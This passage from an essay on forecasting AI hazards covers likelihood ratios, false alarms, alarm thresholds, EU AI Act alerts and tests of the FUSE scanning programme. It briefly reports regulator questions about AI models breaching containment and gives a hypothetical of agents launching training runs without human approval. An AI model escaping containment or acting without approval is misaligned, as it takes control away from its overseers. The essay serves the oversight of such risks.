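| Job postings | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| New computing capacity | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| No patent application | 95% | 99% | 0.96 |

The three ratios multiply to about 11.5, which raises the odds to 0.61 and the probability to 38%.

Finding no patent application barely changed the estimate, which would have been 39% without the search. Only 5% of developers with such a project would have filed an application, so the analyst should expect to find nothing whether or not the project exists. Finding an application would have been much more informative, with a ratio of 5% to 1%, or five. Finding no new computing capacity would also have been informative. Its ratio of 20% to 80%, or 0.25, would on its own have cut the estimate from 5% to 1.3%.

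### Counting one cause twice

Multiplying 3 by 4 is correct only if the postings and the data centre are conditionally independent, meaning that an analyst who already knew whether the suspicion was right would learn nothing about one from the other.

Now suppose the developer had announced a new coding product in the spring. It would need engineers to build the product and chips to run it, so both records could follow from one decision. If the records were independent, 4% of harmless developers (20% of 20%) and 48% of hazardous ones would have both. If projects like this one raise those shares to 10.8% and 54%, the combined ratio falls from 12 to 5, and the final estimate falls from 38% to about 20%.

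To avoid this mistake, an analyst can ask how much evidence each new record adds to the records already counted. Once the job postings have been counted, the data centre should get a ratio of only about 1.7. Further records of the same building, like the several records of one circular deal, should get ratios very close to one.

Two records can also provide more information together than separately. ARBITER, a system for spotting new technologies in papers and patents, therefore links related indicators in a network of probabilities. In *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues explain that treating every indicator separately would lose this extra information.

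The 20% is still a rough figure. If the true joint ratio were between 2.5 and 10, the estimate would range from 11% to 34%. The starting probability matters just as much, and an analyst who began at 1% would finish at about 5%. Reporting such a range is better than arguing over whether the answer is 20% or 22%.

### False alarms among 1,000 projects

Suppose a team monitors 1,000 projects, 10 of which are hazardous, and can choose between three alarm rules. These numbers are also invented.

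| Alarm rule | Hazardous projects flagged | Hazardous projects missed | Harmless projects flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: detects 90%, wrongly flags 30% | 9 | 1 | 297 | 3% |
| Medium: detects 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| Strict: detects 50%, wrongly flags 1% | 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

More than nine in ten of the medium rule's alarms are false because there are 99 harmless projects for every hazardous one, so even a modest error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The same problem arises when governments use lie detectors to look for a few spies among many employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) names three factors that determine how often such a test errs: its accuracy, the threshold for a positive result, and how common its target is.

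A team can raise the share of hazardous projects among those it monitors by choosing what to monitor. Suppose it first narrows the 1,000 projects to the 100 that have the staff and computing capacity for the hazard, including eight of the ten hazardous ones. If the medium rule works equally well on this shorter list, it will produce about 16 alarms, six of them correct. However, the team will never look at the other two hazardous projects.

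### Setting the threshold

Whether 33% is good enough depends on what response the alarm triggers. A false alarm wastes evaluators' time, may delay a harmless product and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. A miss should be measured by the harm that a warning would have prevented, which can be much less than the total harm and is zero if the usable lead time is negative.

If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* is the cost of a miss and *p* is the probability of the hazard, acting is worthwhile when:

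*p > F ÷ (F + M)*

Each response has its own costs and therefore its own threshold. The ratios below are invented, for a hazard of moderate severity.

| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | 49 to 1 | 2% |
| Ask the developer | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Request testing | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| Warn an authority | 1 to 1 | 50% |

At 20%, the hypothetical developer should get a letter with questions. At 38%, the analyst would ask for tests, so counting the coding product twice would have led to a more expensive response than the evidence justified.

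For a hazard that could kill thousands of people, a miss might be 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, which would put the threshold for warning an authority at a probability of about 0.1%. That threshold would justify a warning about nearly all of the 1,000 projects, and an authority that received 1,000 warnings would probably ignore them. The formula treats each alarm separately, but a false alarm does more harm when there are many other alarms. A team watching for severe hazards may do better to rank its projects, send the authority the top few, and use the less demanding responses for the rest.

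### Asking, testing and warning in the EU

EU law provides a similar set of responses for general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office, which enforces these rules, can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Commission can then formally request information and impose fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The next step is to test the model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.

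The law also creates a formal warning, the "qualified alert". A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The panel can also use an alert to report that a model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. At least a simple majority of members must agree, or 31 if every seat is filled, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

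An estimate of 20% from job postings and permits might give the panel "reason to suspect" a risk, but the risk would be hard to call concrete. Test results or an insider's account would make a much stronger case. The alert also has to concern a model, so it is poorly suited to warning about one that a developer has not yet trained.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel has since contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment and what they had changed as a result. These questions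 responded to incidents that had already happened, so they don't show whether the system can act on an early signal.

An independent analyst cannot issue a qualified alert or demand access to a model. But Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, so outsiders can still submit evidence.

### What an alert should state

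An alert needs to give the hazard, the evidence, the probability, the expected date and what would refute it. One about the invented developer might read:

> There is a 20% chance that, between March and September 2027, Developer X will let AI agents start large training runs without a person's approval. The evidence is 14 job postings for agent engineers and a 100 MW building due to open in February. We count these as one signal because both may be for the coding product announced in May. A search found no relevant patents, which is only weak evidence against the warning. If an independent evaluator confirms that a person must approve every run, that would refute the warning. If most of the building is leased to outside customers, the probability would fall to about 10%.

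The hazard is an event that somebody can check, and the date is a range because data centre openings often slip. The refutation condition is the hardest part to write well. It should be something an outsider could plausibly observe but would not expect to see if the warning were correct. "No further evidence by June" would be a poor choice for a secretive developer, since there might be none even if the suspicion were right.

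Under EU law, a qualified alert must identify a contact at the developer and give the facts and reasons, but it need not include a probability, a date or a condition for refutation. The panel can correct, withdraw or close an alert after sending it, according to Springlex (2025). Deciding whether to do so is much easier if the alert states what would refute it.

### Testing a scan on past data

Nobody should trust a scan's probabilities until someone has tested them. Waiting several years for the results of live forecasts is the cleanest test, but an analyst can get a quicker one from old data:

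1. Choose a past date, such as 1 January 2025, and use only records that were public by then, in the versions available at the time.
2. List every project the scan would have covered, including those that later failed or did nothing of interest.
3. Fix the definition of the hazard, the alarm rule and the end date.
4. Give each project a probability, and only then look up what happened.
5. Score the forecasts and compare them with a simple alternative, such as giving every project the same probability.

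People most often skip the second step. The reconstruction of what outsiders knew about DeepSeek fails it because DeepSeek stands out only in hindsight. Lists of technologies that succeeded fail it for the same reason. The first step has become harder because a 2026 language model was probably trained on accounts of the events of 2025, so an analyst who asks it to "forecast" them may be testing its memory.

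The choice of score matters because hazards are rare. In the example with 1,000 projects, somebody who never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time. Weather forecasters avoid rewarding this with the critical success index:

*critical success index = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms + misses)*

It ignores harmless projects that nobody flagged, so a scan that never raises an alarm scores zero. The strict rule in the table scores 5 ÷ (5 + 10 + 5), or 25%. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (one if the event happened, zero if not). Lower scores are better, but giving every project a 1% chance already scores 0.0099, which looks excellent, so the comparison in the last step is necessary.

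Even a careful test may include too few hazards to show how well a scan works. If a scan catches five out of ten hazards, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%. Analysts can get more practice by predicting ordinary events such as product launches and data-centre openings, but that skill may not carry over to hazards.

### FUSE and the storm benchmark

American intelligence agencies made a serious attempt to build and test automated scanners. Their research agency, IARPA, launched the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) programme in September 2011, according to ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program* (2011). FUSE aimed to build software that would continuously search publicly available information for emerging technologies. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* said that little had been done to test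 existing methods against real events.

FUSE ran until 2017. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), which FUSE's founding manager helped write, describes the programme's main difficulty as finding a defensible way to measure success. The programme tried comparing the software's rankings with expert opinion and with how often people later used a technical term. Small counts produced wild growth rates, and information from after the forecast date leaked into the systems' training data.

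FUSE eventually borrowed a benchmark from three-day forecasts of major storms, in which about one warning in three is right and forecasters catch about half of the storms. That gives a critical success index of 25%, the same as the strict rule. People board up their windows because of these forecasts, so a scan can still be useful when most of its alarms are false.

ARBITER came from BAE Systems, which led one of the FUSE teams, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (2012). Babko-Malaya and colleagues gave it documents up to a chosen year and used it to forecast which technical terms would become much more common in patents three years later. For Chinese patents, its forecasts included 47% of the terms that became much more common, and 61% of its forecasts were right. For English patents, the figures appear to be 49% and 52%.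 These give critical success indices of roughly 36% for Chinese patents and 34% for English ones, both well above the storm benchmark.

The researchers attribute the higher share of correct forecasts in Chinese to a larger share of the Chinese terms becoming common, so it does not necessarily mean that ARBITER understood Chinese patents better. The same effect makes rare hazards hard to flag. The best predictors were also fairly simple measures of how quickly use of a term was already growing.

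Klavans and colleagues later tested their method on a much larger scale. They sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities and tried to predict which would increase their share of the world's papers by more than 8% a year over three years. The method met the storm benchmark in six of nine fields. In computing, it caught 64.5% of the fast-growing communities in a test from 2014, and 42.9% of its forecasts were right. In a field that includes law, politics and economics, only 19.7% were right.

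These figures leave out communities with fewer than 20 papers a year. With those included, the method fell short of 25% in every year, which is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to notice a subject while it is still small. Klavans and colleagues also set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew, which nobody could have known in advance. The growth rate was fairly steady among larger communities, so a forecaster could have guessed the number reasonably well, but the test still used a little information from the future.

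In their forecasts from 2018, the ten AI topics with the highest scores included generative adversarial networks, image captioning and hate speech detection. None was named after large language models, though "word embedding" and "few-shot learning" were related to them. Even a correct forecast that a topic will grow is not a warning about risk, because it doesn't predict who will use the technology or whether it will harm anyone.

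A method can also raise too many alarms. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* applied the same method to 55,975 communities and flagged 3–4% of them, or roughly 1,700 to 2,200. If a third of those forecasts were right, more than 1,000 would be false alarms.

More recently, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, found that new combinations of technologies leave traces in the language of patents, sometimes decades before the combinations themselves appear. This could help a government decide which subjects to study, but it is less useful for an alarm, which needs an approximate date. FUSE and its successors are good evidence that software can predict growth in a subject from public documents, but they did not test whether anyone can predict a hazard from a particular AI developer.

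### Public evidence that forecasters underweighted

An analyst can have the right evidence and still give it too little weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

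| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

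Todd could have made better forecasts with public information. By early 2025, public data showed that progress had sped up in 2024, but it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores can hide fast progress.

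Forecasting midway between the two trends was reasonable at first, but less so as more results arrived. Suppose a forecaster thought the two trends equally likely, then saw two independent results that were each three times as probable under the faster one. The forecaster should then have given the faster trend a 90% probability. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

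The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected original insight to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers, and partly for that reason had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027.

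Faster progress in AI raised all four numbers in the table, so counting each miss as separate proof that forecasters are too cautious would repeat the mistake with the job postings and the data centre. Responding to the misses by adopting the fastest available forecast would also be a mistake. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

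Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. An analyst who has learned to expect new capabilities sooner should therefore not assume that every harm will come sooner by the same amount.
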